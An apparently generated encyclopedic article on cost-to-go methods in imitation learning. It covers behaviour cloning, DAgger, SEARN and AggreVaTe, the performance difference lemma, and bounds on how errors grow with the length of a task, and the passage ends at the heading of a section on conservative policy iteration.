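# Cost-to-go oracles in imitation learning: SEARN, AggreVaTe, LOLS and their descendants

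## Imitation learning and the cost-to-go oracle

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to carry out a task from an expert's behaviour. The expert may be a person, a planning program too slow for everyday use, a larger neural network, or a rule that takes the right answers from annotated training data. Roboticists use imitation learning to teach machines to drive and handle objects, and developers of language models use it to train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The simplest method is to record what the expert did and train the program to do the same.

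Some methods also use the expert to estimate how much each possible action in a given situation would cost by the end of the task if a given policy took over afterwards, and they train on those estimates. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced one such method, SEARN, for language problems in which a program builds its output one decision at a time. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe, short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate", which applies the idea to control tasks such as driving. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduced LOLS, "Locally Optimal Learning to Search", which was designed to work even when the expert is poor.

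### States, actions and costs

Chang and colleagues illustrate the setting with the task of tagging each word of "John saw Mary" with its part of speech. The only tags are N for noun and V for verb, so the right answer is N V N. The horizon T is the number of decisions in one run, which is 3 for a program that tags the words from left to right. The state is the sentence and the tags assigned so far, and the action is the next tag. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The total cost of a run is the number of wrong tags, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over sentences and any randomness in the policy.

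The expert is easy to define because the training data include the correct tags. It assigns the correct tag to the next word, whatever tags came before. The learner must choose tags without seeing the correct ones.

The cost-to-go Q^π(s,a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following policy π to the end. Suppose the first action is a mistake, and "John" gets the tag V. If the expert e finishes the sentence, it tags the other two words correctly, so Q^e(start, V) = 1. Now suppose a crude learner π finishes instead. It starts with N and then alternates, giving N after every V and V after every N. Without the initial mistake, it would tag this sentence perfectly. After the mistake, it continues with N and V, so all three tags are wrong and Q^π(start, V) = 3. The cost-to-go of a mistake therefore depends on which policy acts afterwards, and that choice accounts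 for much of the difference between the methods in this family.

V^π(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards when π makes every choice. At the start of the sentence it is 0 for both the expert and the alternating learner. The advantage of an action is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), so tagging "John" as a verb has an advantage of 1 with respect to the expert and 3 with respect to the learner. Because a positive advantage marks a bad action when working with costs, *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) calls the same quantity a "disadvantage". The signs are reversed in papers that maximise reward.

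### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on a record of the expert's actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a procedure in which the expert performs the task several times while each state and the action the expert took there are recorded. The state–action pairs are then pooled, regardless of which run they came from. Without further input from the expert, training adjusts the policy's parameters until the policy gives the recorded actions a high probability or, for continuous actions such as a steering angle, until the squared difference between its actions and the recorded ones is small.

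The weakness of cloning is that the tagger is trained only on sentences whose earlier tags are correct. Once it tags "John" as a verb, it is in a state unlike any in its training data, where a second mistake is more likely than the first was. The next section covers the theory of how fast such errors accumulate over a long task.

DAgger (for "Dataset Aggregation") adds states that the learner visits to the training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start as in behaviour cloning, by training a first policy on the expert's runs. They then let this policy run the task, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every state the policy visits. They add these state-action pairs to the dataset, train the next policy on all of it, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds, keeping the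 policy that does best on validation data. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states. In the tagging task, the dataset eventually includes the state in which "John" already has the wrong tag, paired with the expert's tag for "saw", which is still V.

Both procedures are in current use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train small language models to repair software, with a larger model as the expert. In robotics, where the expert is often a person who will label only so many states, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists variants that need fewer labels. ThriftyDAgger, for instance, uses the expert only in states that seem unfamiliar or risky.

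### What an action label leaves out

DAgger corrects the choice of training states, but it still scores the learner by agreement with the expert and counts every disagreement the same. Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. If the car drives off the edge, the expert becomes very easy to imitate, because from then on it always chooses to go straight. A method that scores only agreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

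Counting disagreements with the expert can rank a learner that crashes above one that drives safely. In a hypothetical drive of 100 steps, one learner stays on the road and differs from the expert at five steps, each time by a harmless twitch of the wheel. Another drives off a cliff at the first step and agrees with the expert for the remaining 99. Measured on the states each learner visits, the first has an error rate of 5 per cent and the second 1 per cent. Behaviour cloning never sees the states below the cliff, since the expert does not go there, but it also gives a mistake at the edge the same weight as one on an open stretch.

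None of this would matter if the learner could copy the expert perfectly. Most learners cannot, because their sensors are worse, their networks are smaller or their data run out. They will inevitably make some mistakes, and an action label does not indicate which ones to accept.

In one state on the cliff road, the car is at a bend with 50 steps left, and each step has a cost of at most 1. The expert would steer round the bend and incur no further cost. Braking hard loses one step. Going straight sends the car over the edge, and it incurs the full cost at each of the 50 steps.

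| Action at the bend | As a label | Expert's cost-to-go Q^e | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer round | right | 0 | 0 |
| Brake hard | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Go straight on | wrong | 50 | 50 |

Suppose two learners both find this bend hard to recognise. The first brakes by mistake one time in ten, and the second goes straight on by mistake one time in twenty-five. The second agrees with the expert's labels more often, 96 per cent of the time against 90, but its expected cost is 0.04 × 50 = 2, twenty times the first learner's 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

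The middle columns of the table show the difference between an action label and a cost-to-go oracle. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines such an oracle as a function that returns the expert's Q for a given state and action. Sun and colleagues use the term for a function that returns the expert's V for a state, and they allow it to be an estimate. The second form gives the first, since Q^e(s,a) is the immediate cost of a plus the expected V^e of the next state. The estimate can come from running the expert to the end, from search or from a learned model, and these methods require very different amounts of effort. Ross and Bagnell point out that even a crude estimate, enough to give the cliff a very high cost, may improve the policy.

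An action label is in effect a cost table with 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* makes this connection exact by replacing the cost-to-go with this 0-1 loss, which lets AggreVaTe run on action labels alone. A full table of costs-to-go can also show that the expert is wrong, which plain copying cannot detect. If an action has a lower Q^e than the expert's choice, its advantage is negative, and a learner that takes it once and then behaves like the expert does better than the expert.

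The oracle's cost-to-go also differs from the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from the rewards or costs of its own actions. That signal covers only what has just happened. A car that turns towards the edge may incur no cost for another two steps, and the learner has to work out, over many runs, which earlier decision caused it. The cost-to-go already includes the later consequences of an action, assuming the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

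This richer feedback requires a measure of cost, which DAgger does not need. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger for cases in which the true cost of an action may be unknown, and an expert can often show what to do without being able to score the alternatives. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* They study a setting in which the learner may ask for the expert's actions but sees no rewards, and they note that it is then unclear how to estimate the expert's values directly. AggreVaTe belongs to a separate setting in which the learner observes those values. Tagging is an easy case because the cost of any output can be computed from the annotated sentence.

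### Roll in, deviate, roll out

An oracle by itself is not much use to a learner that does not know where to consult it. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a method that only queried the oracle, and never ran the task, would need a number of queries on the order of the number of states times the number of actions. The methods in this family therefore combine it with runs of the task, and Chang and colleagues describe a common scheme:

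1. Roll in: run a policy from the start to reach some state.
2. Deviate: in that state, try each available action in turn.
3. Roll out: after each one, run a policy to the end of the task and note the total cost.
4. Subtract the lowest of these totals from all of them, and store the state's features together with the resulting list of costs.
5. Train the policy on the stored examples, and start again with the new policy.

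Suppose that randomness early in training makes the alternating learner tag "John" as V. The roll-in stops there, and the next word is "saw". If the expert rolls out, tag V leads to a final total of 1 and tag N to a total of 2, so the stored costs are 0 for V and 1 for N. If the alternating learner rolls out, V still leads to 1 but N leads to 3, so the stored costs are 0 and 2. V is the best action in both cases, but the second set of costs puts twice the weight on choosing it.

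Trying each of K actions at each of T positions takes T times K roll-outs, or six for this sentence. This is easy when a computer can restore any earlier state, but a real car cannot go back to the bend and try again. The basic version of AggreVaTe therefore interrupts each run at one random step, tries a single action and lets the expert finish. This yields one training example per run, where DAgger would collect T.

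Without the costs, the scheme is only a way of collecting states. Li and colleagues call one of their variants "AggreVaTe-style" because the student model begins each run and the teacher completes it. But they train on the teacher's actions and use no costs, so in the terms used above the variant is closer to DAgger.

Step 5 requires a cost-sensitive classifier. In ordinary classification, each example has an input and one correct label. Cost-sensitive classification, as Daumé and colleagues define it, replaces the correct label with a list of costs, one for every possible label, and aims to find a function whose chosen labels have the lowest expected cost. For the bend in the road the list is (0, 1, 50), so a classifier that can't separate all three actions will confuse steering with braking first, because that mistake adds the least cost. Standard software can solve the problem once it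 has been converted to a more common form. Daumé and colleagues convert it into a set of yes-or-no classifications. Ross and Bagnell suggest using least-squares regression to predict the cost of each action, then choosing the action with the lowest prediction. Regression also works when only one action per state has a measured cost.

The repetition in the last step raises a difficulty of its own. Each new policy visits different states, so each round presents a different training problem, and a policy fitted only to the latest round may undo what the previous one had learned. DAgger and AggreVaTe handle this with no-regret online learning. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i and only then discovers the loss function ℓ_i for that round, which here is the average loss on the states that π_i visits. Its regret after N rounds is

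(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π),

the gap between its own average loss and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one for which any positive gap shrinks to zero as N grows, even if the sequence of losses is unfavourable. Retraining on all the data so far, as DAgger does, is a method known as Follow-The-Leader, and it has this property for suitably curved (strongly convex) losses. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) stresses that pooling the data is not essential and that other no-regret methods, gradient descent among them, serve as well. The promise is a relative one. If every policy the learner can represent does badly on the states it meets, a no-regret learner will do about as badly as the best of them.

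SEARN, AggreVaTe and LOLS all follow the scheme, and they differ mainly in which policy they run before and after the deviation. SEARN's "initial policy" and LOLS's "reference policy" are both names for the expert.

| Method | Who rolls in | Who rolls out |
|---|---|---|
| SEARN | The current policy, a random mixture of the expert and the classifiers learned so far | The same mixture; in practice often the expert alone, as a shortcut |
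| AggreVaTe | The current learner, optionally with some decisions by the expert | The expert |
| LOLS | The current learner | For each roll-out, the expert with probability β, otherwise the current learner |

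## How errors grow with the length of the task

A learner makes mistakes at individual steps, but its performance is measured by the cost of the whole run. The performance difference lemma expresses the gap in performance between a learner and the expert as a sum of single-step advantages. The classical guarantees for behaviour cloning and DAgger follow from it in a few lines.

### The performance difference lemma

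For a task of T steps the lemma is

J(π) − J(e) = Σ_t E[Q^e(s_t, a_t) − V^e(s_t)],

where t runs from 1 to T, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t when the learner π runs the task. The learner's extra cost is therefore the expert's advantage at the actions the learner takes, in the states the learner visits, added up over the run. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for tasks with no fixed end, and Viano and colleagues trace the lemma back to Howard in 1960.

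The proof that Ross and colleagues give uses a series of hybrid policies. Let h_t be the policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so that h_0 is the expert and h_T is the learner. Then

J(π) − J(e) = [J(h_1) − J(h_0)] + [J(h_2) − J(h_1)] + … + [J(h_T) − J(h_{T−1})],

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Now take a single bracket. The policies h_t and h_{t−1} behave identically for the first t − 1 steps, so they arrive at step t in the same states with the same probabilities. There h_t takes the learner's action and h_{t−1} takes the expert's, and from the next step on the expert controls both. The remaining cost is Q^e(s_t, a_t) in one case and V^e(s_t) in the other, so the bracket is the expected advantage at step t. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance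 Difference Lemma*, gets the same identity by splitting off the first step and repeating the argument on what is left.

We can check this on the run where the alternating learner gets all three tags of "John saw Mary" wrong. The expert's total is 0. The total is 1 if the expert takes over after one tag, 2 if it takes over after two, and 3 if it never does. Each wrong tag adds 1, and the sum is the learner's extra cost. On the cliff road, going straight at the bend has an advantage of 50 and every later action has an advantage of 0, so agreeing with the expert at the bottom of the cliff offsets none of the 50.

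This identity, which is exact and holds for any expert, good or bad, is the reason to train on the expert's cost-to-go. Since V^e(s) does not depend on what the learner does, choosing actions with a low Q^e(s,a) is the same as choosing actions with a low advantage, and if the advantages sum to less than zero, the learner beats the expert. Running the learner produces the states, and the oracle supplies the costs. Q^e stays fixed throughout training, whereas the learner's own cost-to-go changes with every update. Only the states the learner visits change, and the no-regret updates handle this change.

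### The bound for behaviour cloning

The lemma holds for any two policies, so the learner and the expert can trade places:

J(π) − J(e) = Σ_t E[V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, e(s_t))],

where the expert now generates the states and e(s_t) is its action. This form suits cloning, which measures its errors on the expert's states. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that ε is the learner's error rate: the probability, averaged over the T steps, that it picks a different action from the expert. Agreement contributes nothing to the sum. A disagreement at step t contributes at most the cost of all the remaining steps, which is never more than T. The probabilities of disagreement add up to Tε, so

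J(π) ≤ J(e) + T²ε.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed this quadratic growth and gave an example with J(π) = (1 − εT)J(e) + T²ε, which reaches the bound when the expert's cost is zero. A learner gets that total if it errs only at the first step, with probability Tε, and an error there incurs the full cost at all T steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the same argument gives about half as much, εT(T + 1)/2.

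If T = 100 and ε = 0.01, so that the learner agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time, the bound on the extra cost is 100. This guarantees nothing, because a run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100. The error rate would have to fall to one in 10,000 to bring the bound down to 1.

That might look like an artefact of worst-case analysis, but a theorem by Matti Kääriäinen, which Daumé and colleagues quote, describes a simple problem in which cloning does badly. The task is to label a sequence with two possible labels. In training, the classifier predicts each label from the correct previous one and has error rate ε. At test time it has only its own previous prediction, and the expected number of wrong labels is

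T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

A flip is one kind of mistake that produces exactly this formula. Suppose each correct label follows from the one before, and the classifier misapplies the rule with probability ε. After one mistake, it applies the rule correctly to a wrong label, so its labels stay wrong until it misapplies the rule again. The chance of being wrong at step t is then (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which approaches one half as t grows. With ε = 0.01, the expected number of errors is about 28.7 in a sequence of 100 and about 475 in a sequence of 1,000, where random guessing would average 500.

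Daumé and colleagues write that the total is close to T/2 for small ε or large T, but this is true only for large T. For a fixed T, the total falls to zero as ε shrinks (it is about 4.7 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001). Ross and colleagues correctly describe it as growing like T²ε when ε is small.

### The bound for DAgger, and recoverability

DAgger measures errors on the learner's own states, so the lemma applies in its original form. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's cost-to-go, in any state the learner reaches:

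Q^e(s,a) − V^e(s) ≤ u for every action a.

If the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability ε on these states, each term in the lemma is at most u times the probability of disagreement at that step. The sum is at most uTε, so

J(π) ≤ J(e) + uTε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1 if u = 1 and at most 50 if u = 50. The table gives the bounds for two task lengths at the same error rate.

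| With ε = 0.01 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible cost of a run | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cloning bound, T²ε | 100 | 10,000 |
| Kääriäinen's example | 28.7 | 475 |
| DAgger bound, u = 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DAgger bound, u = 50 | 50 | 500 |

The size of u depends on how well the expert can recover from someone else's mistake, a property known as recoverability. In tagging, u is 1, because the expert gets the next word right whatever came before. On the cliff road, it is at least 50. Ross and colleagues also consider tasks between these extremes, in which the effect of a mistake fades while the expert is in control. For example, if the extra cost starts at 1 and halves at each step, u is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, however long the task. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

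Comparing the two bounds at equal ε somewhat favors DAgger. For cloning, ε is the error on the expert's states, while for DAgger it is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds. These include many the expert would never visit, and it may be hard for a small network to do well on all of them. In Kääriäinen's problem, if the learner's only information is its previous prediction, it can't tell that it has gone wrong, and its error on its own states will be high however many labels the expert provides. The full theorem also adds a constant to the bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, assuming unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, it requires on the order of u²T² rounds.

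### Error reductions and regret reductions

Both bounds are reductions, which turn a guarantee about a simple classification problem into a guarantee about the whole task. They are called error reductions because they depend on the learner's raw error rate. This makes them loose when some of the error is unavoidable. Suppose a car meets obstacles at 10 of its 100 steps, and the expert tosses a coin to decide whether to pass on the left or the right. No learner can predict the coin, so ε is at least 0.05. With u = 50, the DAgger formula gives an extra cost of 250, although both sides are equally safe and the true extra cost is zero.

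A regret reduction depends only on how much worse the learner is than the best possible predictor, and for the obstacles that difference is zero. With action labels, however, subtracting the unavoidable error from ε does not repair the DAgger bound. On a foggy road, for example, a bend and a straight stretch might look the same to the learner's camera. If one stretch in ten is a bend, "go straight" is the best prediction of the expert's label, so its regret as a prediction is zero. But it sends the car over the edge at every bend. Each fall has a cost of 50, so the average cost is 0.1 × 50 = 5 per stretch. Braking every time has a cost of only 1 per stretch, even though it never matches the expert's label.

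With the expert's cost-to-go as the loss, going straight counts as 5, braking as 1 and the choice of side at an obstacle as 0, and these are the amounts that the lemma adds to the learner's cost. Ross and Bagnell call AggreVaTe a regret reduction because its bound depends on the gap in Q^e between the learner's action and the best one, and they call DAgger an error reduction, which is weaker. They warn that "regret" in this phrase is measured against the best possible predictor, whereas in no-regret online learning it is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight.

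### Cloning without the horizon penalty

For more than a decade, the usual conclusion from these bounds was that error grows in proportion to T² with cloning but only to T with interaction. Foster, Block and Misra revised this conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) by analysing cloning with the log loss, which trains the policy to minimise the sum of −log π(a|s) over all the expert's recorded actions. This is standard practice in training language models. Because the probability of a run includes the product of the policy's action probabilities as a factor, minimising the sum selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most likely.

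The argument is easiest to see when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. Suppose a candidate would depart from the expert's actions somewhere in a fraction p of the expert's runs. Each recorded run then has probability p of exposing it, and the chance that it survives n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If the policy class Π contains |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

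p = log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound p does not depend on the length of the task. If a run can cost at most R, the extra cost of a surviving policy is at most Rp, because the policy differs from the expert in at most a fraction p of runs. With a million candidates, 2,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, p is about 0.0092. For a task of 100 steps that each cost at most 1, the extra cost is then at most about 0.92.

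This result is consistent with the T²ε bound. The older comparison held the error per step fixed as the task grew longer. A learner that errs independently at 1 per cent of steps departs from the expert in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. Foster, Block and Misra instead held the number of recorded runs fixed. A longer run contains more of the expert's decisions, which give more chances to rule out a bad policy.

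*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the general theorem, which also covers random policies. Let P and Q be the distributions of the learner's and the expert's runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between them, ½∫(√P − √Q)², is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n. The extra cost is then at most of order R·log(|Π|/δ)/n for a deterministic expert. For a random expert, the leading term is R times the square root of log(|Π|/δ)/n, so this bound falls more slowly as data accumulate.

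The horizon disappears completely only under these conditions:

- The class Π contains the expert's policy (realizability), and the learner finds the policy in Π with the lowest log loss.
- The recorded actions come from the expert the learner is to match, without corruption.
- R, the range of the total cost, does not grow with T. This is reasonable for a maths problem whose final answer is right or wrong. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the extra cost still grows linearly.
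- log |Π| does not grow with T. A network that uses the same parameters at every step can satisfy this, but a policy with a separate rule for each step can't.

The last condition explains an older result that seems to conflict with the theorem. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, cite a lower bound of order T²/n for policies stored as tables. If a table has its own entry for every state at every step, log |Π| is proportional to T, so with R = T the theorem's bound is also quadratic in T.

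According to Sriraman and colleagues, cloning is also minimax optimal under the theorem's conditions, meaning that no method, even an interactive one, has a better worst case. An interactive method may still do better on a particular task, such as one in which the expert recovers easily.

### Continuous actions

The theorem relies on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly in most runs, which a tagger can do but a robot arm can't. If the expert turns a joint by 3.2170 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.2171, the actions are different, and by this standard the learner departs from the expert in every run. With continuous actions, a learner can only get close to the expert's action, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that being close guarantees much less than matching it exactly.

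In some problems, any smooth, deterministic learner has an error in execution that is exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than the best achievable error on the expert's data. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control. Adding random noise to the learner's actions does not help if the noise is the same in every state. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from recorded expert runs, including offline reinforcement learning. An error that grows by 10 per cent a step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

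The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it faces. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate either expert poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors then lead to larger ones.

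A simulation of one such system confirmed this. A policy cloned with a squared-error loss drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually refining random noise, drifted less, and less still when it predicted four or eight actions at a time and executed them without observing the state in between (action chunking). Sending no control signal gave larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy.

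Cloning may therefore still work in robotics. The exponential penalty is proved for a class of simple policies that excludes diffusion policies and action chunking, both already popular there. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and this wider data collection. Its premise is that changing the learning procedure alone can't remove the exponential growth. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself may be unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable for every method that learns only from expert demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it produces.

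Another approach is to make the actions discrete. Many robot-control models built on language-model architectures already do this by sorting each continuous action into one of a fixed number of bins. Cao and Xie found that log-loss cloning then has an error that grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the dynamics are stable and the binned policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. This means that nearby states must lead to similar probabilities over actions, ignoring very small differences between the actions. It is not enough that a small change in the state causes a small change in the action. Even when both conditions hold, rounding each action to its bin leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

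### What interaction still adds

When actions are discrete, the expert is noise-free and the learner can represent the expert's policy, a long task is not by itself a reason to prefer DAgger to cloning. The claim that error must grow as T² with cloning but only as T with interaction therefore does not hold in general. Interaction has a provable advantage when one of those conditions fails, as in unstable continuous systems.

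Noise in the expert's actions can also make long tasks harder to learn. Sriraman and colleagues model an expert that takes its intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution, while the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. If the learner has only recorded runs, the number it needs grows roughly like (1 − η)^(−T), even if it knows η and the noise distribution, because clean runs become rare. With η = 0.05 and T = 100, only about one run in 170 contains no corrupted action. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in states it reaches itself, the number of rounds grows only as T². The learner's own actions need not contain the noise, so the noise corrupts individual labels but doesn't divert the whole run.

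Their experiments agree with the theory. Their interactive method clearly beat cloning on two tasks with a noisy expert: adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a fifth of the expert's actions corrupted, and school-level maths problems, with an expert language model sampled very erratically. With a clean expert, it was only competitive with cloning. Because the noise in both tests was heavy, they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in ordinary use.

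Interaction can also help when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues proved that a learner that queries the expert along its own runs can succeed if it can represent just the expert's value function, and that no method restricted to recorded runs can do so efficiently without further assumptions. Their algorithm, OVI, starts from the performance difference lemma. Without a cost-to-go oracle, it never observes Q^e, so it has to search for a policy whose advantage would be small under every candidate value function in its class.

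## SEARN: replacing the expert a little at a time

Daumé and colleagues designed SEARN for structured prediction, where the output has many interdependent parts, such as the tags of a sentence or the words of a summary. A tagger should train on the states that its own earlier tags produce, with costs that reflect the tags it will choose later. But those states and costs aren't available until the tagger exists, as Daumé (2009) describes in *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction*. SEARN solves this circular problem by letting the expert make every decision at first and then handing decisions over to learned classifiers, a small random share at a time.

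### The algorithm

SEARN needs training data with correct outputs, a way to build an output one decision at a time, a loss function that can score any finished output, a cost-sensitive learner and a starting policy. The starting policy is the expert e. In each state, e picks the action that leads to the lowest final loss if all later decisions are also the best possible. It reads the correct output, so it is available only during training. If h is the current policy, the algorithm runs as follows:

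1. Set h equal to e.
2. Run h on every training example and record the state at each step.
3. In each state, try every action, let h finish the output each time, and store the resulting costs.
4. Train a classifier h′ on the examples from this round.
5. Replace h with βh′ + (1 − β)h, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
6. If h still depends noticeably on the expert, discard the examples and return to step 2. Otherwise remove the expert from h and return what is left.

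The sum in step 5 means that the new policy makes a new random choice at every step of the run, using h′ with probability β and the old h otherwise. The old h is itself a mixture, so after I rounds the expert makes a given decision with probability (1 − β)^I, and the classifier from round i makes it with probability β(1 − β)^(I−i). With β = 0.1, the expert's share is 90 per cent after one round, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. When step 6 removes the expert, it scales up the classifiers' shares so that they sum to 1.

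In the first round h is the expert, so the classifier trains on the expert's states. If the loss is the number of wrong tags, this round is behaviour cloning. Later rounds also include states that the classifiers' mistakes lead to. SEARN starts each round with an empty set of examples and keeps the old classifiers, whereas DAgger keeps its old examples.

### Costs under the current mixture

Step 3 rolls out h, so the stored cost of action a in state s is Q^h(s,a) minus the lowest Q^h(s,a′) of any action a′. These costs change from round to round, even for the same state.

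In the "John saw Mary" example, suppose that every round produces the learner that alternates between N and V, and let w be its share of the mixture. If "John" gets the wrong tag V, the mixture tags "saw" wrongly with probability w. It can get "Mary" wrong only after that second mistake, again with probability w, so the expected number of wrong tags is 1 + w + w². In the first round this number is 1, because w is 0 and the mixture is just the expert. With β = 0.1, it is 1.11 in the second round and about 2.08 after ten updates, and it approaches 3 as the expert's share vanishes. The training examples therefore put more and more weight on avoiding a mistake from which the learner can't recover.

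Daumé later used SEARN to train a parser, a program that finds which word in a sentence depends on which, without any annotated trees. The learner builds a tree and then predicts the sentence's words from it, and only wrong words add to the loss. The expert builds a random tree but gets every word right, because it can see the sentence. If the expert predicts the words, every choice made while building the tree leads to a loss of zero, so the expert's costs can't show the learner which trees are better. After the first round, however, the mixture sometimes uses a learned classifier to predict the words, and trees that make the words easier to predict lead to lower losses. The resulting parser got 45.4 per cent of the links right on test sentences, compared with 21.0 per cent for the random starting policy and 49.0 per cent for the best earlier unsupervised system.

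Because h is random, Q^h is an average over many possible completions. Daumé and colleagues list three ways to estimate it:

- Run h to the end many times after each action and average the losses.
- Run it once per action, using the same random numbers for every action so that luck affects them all alike.
- Let the expert finish instead, which often requires only a simple formula.

The SEARN paper recommends averaging over several runs when there is enough compute. On easy problems, though, using the expert to estimate costs worked about as well, and it usually beat using a single run, whose costs are noisy. This shortcut loses the rising costs seen in the tagging example, and it produces the same costs that AggreVaTe uses by design.

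### How much harm one round can do

Each round replaces part of a very good policy with a learned one, so the cost will usually go up. The policy degradation lemma limits the increase. Let ℓ be the expected cost of h′ on the examples of its round, averaged over the T steps, and let c_max be the expected loss of the worst possible output. The new policy calls h′ at each step with probability β, and the proof considers how many times this happens in one run:

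- **Never**, with probability (1 − β)^T. The run is then an ordinary run of h, with expected cost J(h).
- **Once**, with probability Tβ(1 − β)^(T−1). Here h controls every step before and after the call, which is exactly the one-step deviation that the training examples measure. The expected cost is at most J(h) + ℓ. It may be lower, because ℓ compares h′ with the best action, and h does not always take the best action.
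- **More than once.** The second call may come in a state that the training examples do not cover, so the proof assumes the worst, c_max. The chance that h′ acts at two particular steps is β², and there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of steps, so the probability of this case is at most ½T²β².

Weighting the costs by their probabilities gives

J(h_new) ≤ J(h) + Tβℓ + ½T²β²c_max.

SEARN replaces the expert slowly to reduce the last term's total over training. Halving β cuts the middle term by half and the last term by three quarters. Replacing the expert then takes twice as many rounds, so the middle terms add up to the same amount as before, but the last terms add up to half as much.

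### The guarantee for the final policy

Suppose SEARN runs for C/β rounds, and let ℓ_avg be the average of ℓ over them. Adding up the lemma's terms gives an increase of CTℓ_avg + ½CT²βc_max. Removing the expert can then add more. The mixture would have called the expert somewhere in a run with probability at most T(1 − β)^(C/β), which is no more than Te^(−C), and each such run can cost at most c_max extra. In total,

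J(h_last) ≤ J(e) + CTℓ_avg + c_max(½CT²β + Te^(−C)).

With β = 1/T³ and C = 2 ln T, the two terms in brackets become (ln T)/T and 1/T, and the theorem follows: after 2T³ ln T rounds,

J(h_last) ≤ J(e) + 2Tℓ_avg ln T + (1 + ln T)c_max/T.

If the classifiers err with probability ε and each error adds at most u to the final cost, then ℓ_avg is at most uε and the main term of SEARN's bound is 2uTε ln T, compared with uTε for DAgger. Daumé and colleagues say that other approaches can remove the factor ln T. The larger difference is in u. For DAgger, u depends on how well the expert recovers from a mistake, while for SEARN it depends on how well the current mixture recovers, and that mixture contains less and less of the expert. If the classifiers recover badly, u can grow in proportion to T even in a task where the expert recovers at once.

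For an output of only ten decisions, the theorem requires β = 0.001 and about 4,600 rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. The bound is then J(e) + 46ℓ_avg + 0.33c_max. If the loss is the number of wrong tags, c_max is 10, so the bound allows 3.3 wrong tags out of ten even when every classifier is perfect. For 100 decisions, the theorem requires 9.2 million rounds.

These settings are so cautious because the proof treats every call to h′ as a departure from h. In practice, a good classifier usually picks the action that h would have picked, and such a call does no harm. Daumé and colleagues therefore chose β in each round by trying several values on held-out data, which they also used to decide when to stop. In the parsing experiments, Daumé fixed β at 0.1. Parsing a ten-word sentence takes up to 20 actions, for which the theorem would require about 48,000 rounds, but a version trained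 on annotated trees stopped after an average of 24. With β = 0.1 and T = 20, the last term of the lemma is 2c_max in a single round, so the theory guarantees nothing here, and only test results support using a large β.

### Conservative policy iteration

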